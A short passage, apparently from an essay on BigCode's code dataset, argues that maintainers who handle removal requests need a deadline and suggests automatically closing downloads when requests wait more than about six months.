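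Sharing the work still makes sense when each person does something others can't. Only programmers can say which code they want removed, and only the maintainers can rebuild the dataset. The maintainers' part needs a deadline because nobody else can do it. BigCode could have set one by automatically closing downloads whenever removal requests had waited more than, say, six months.
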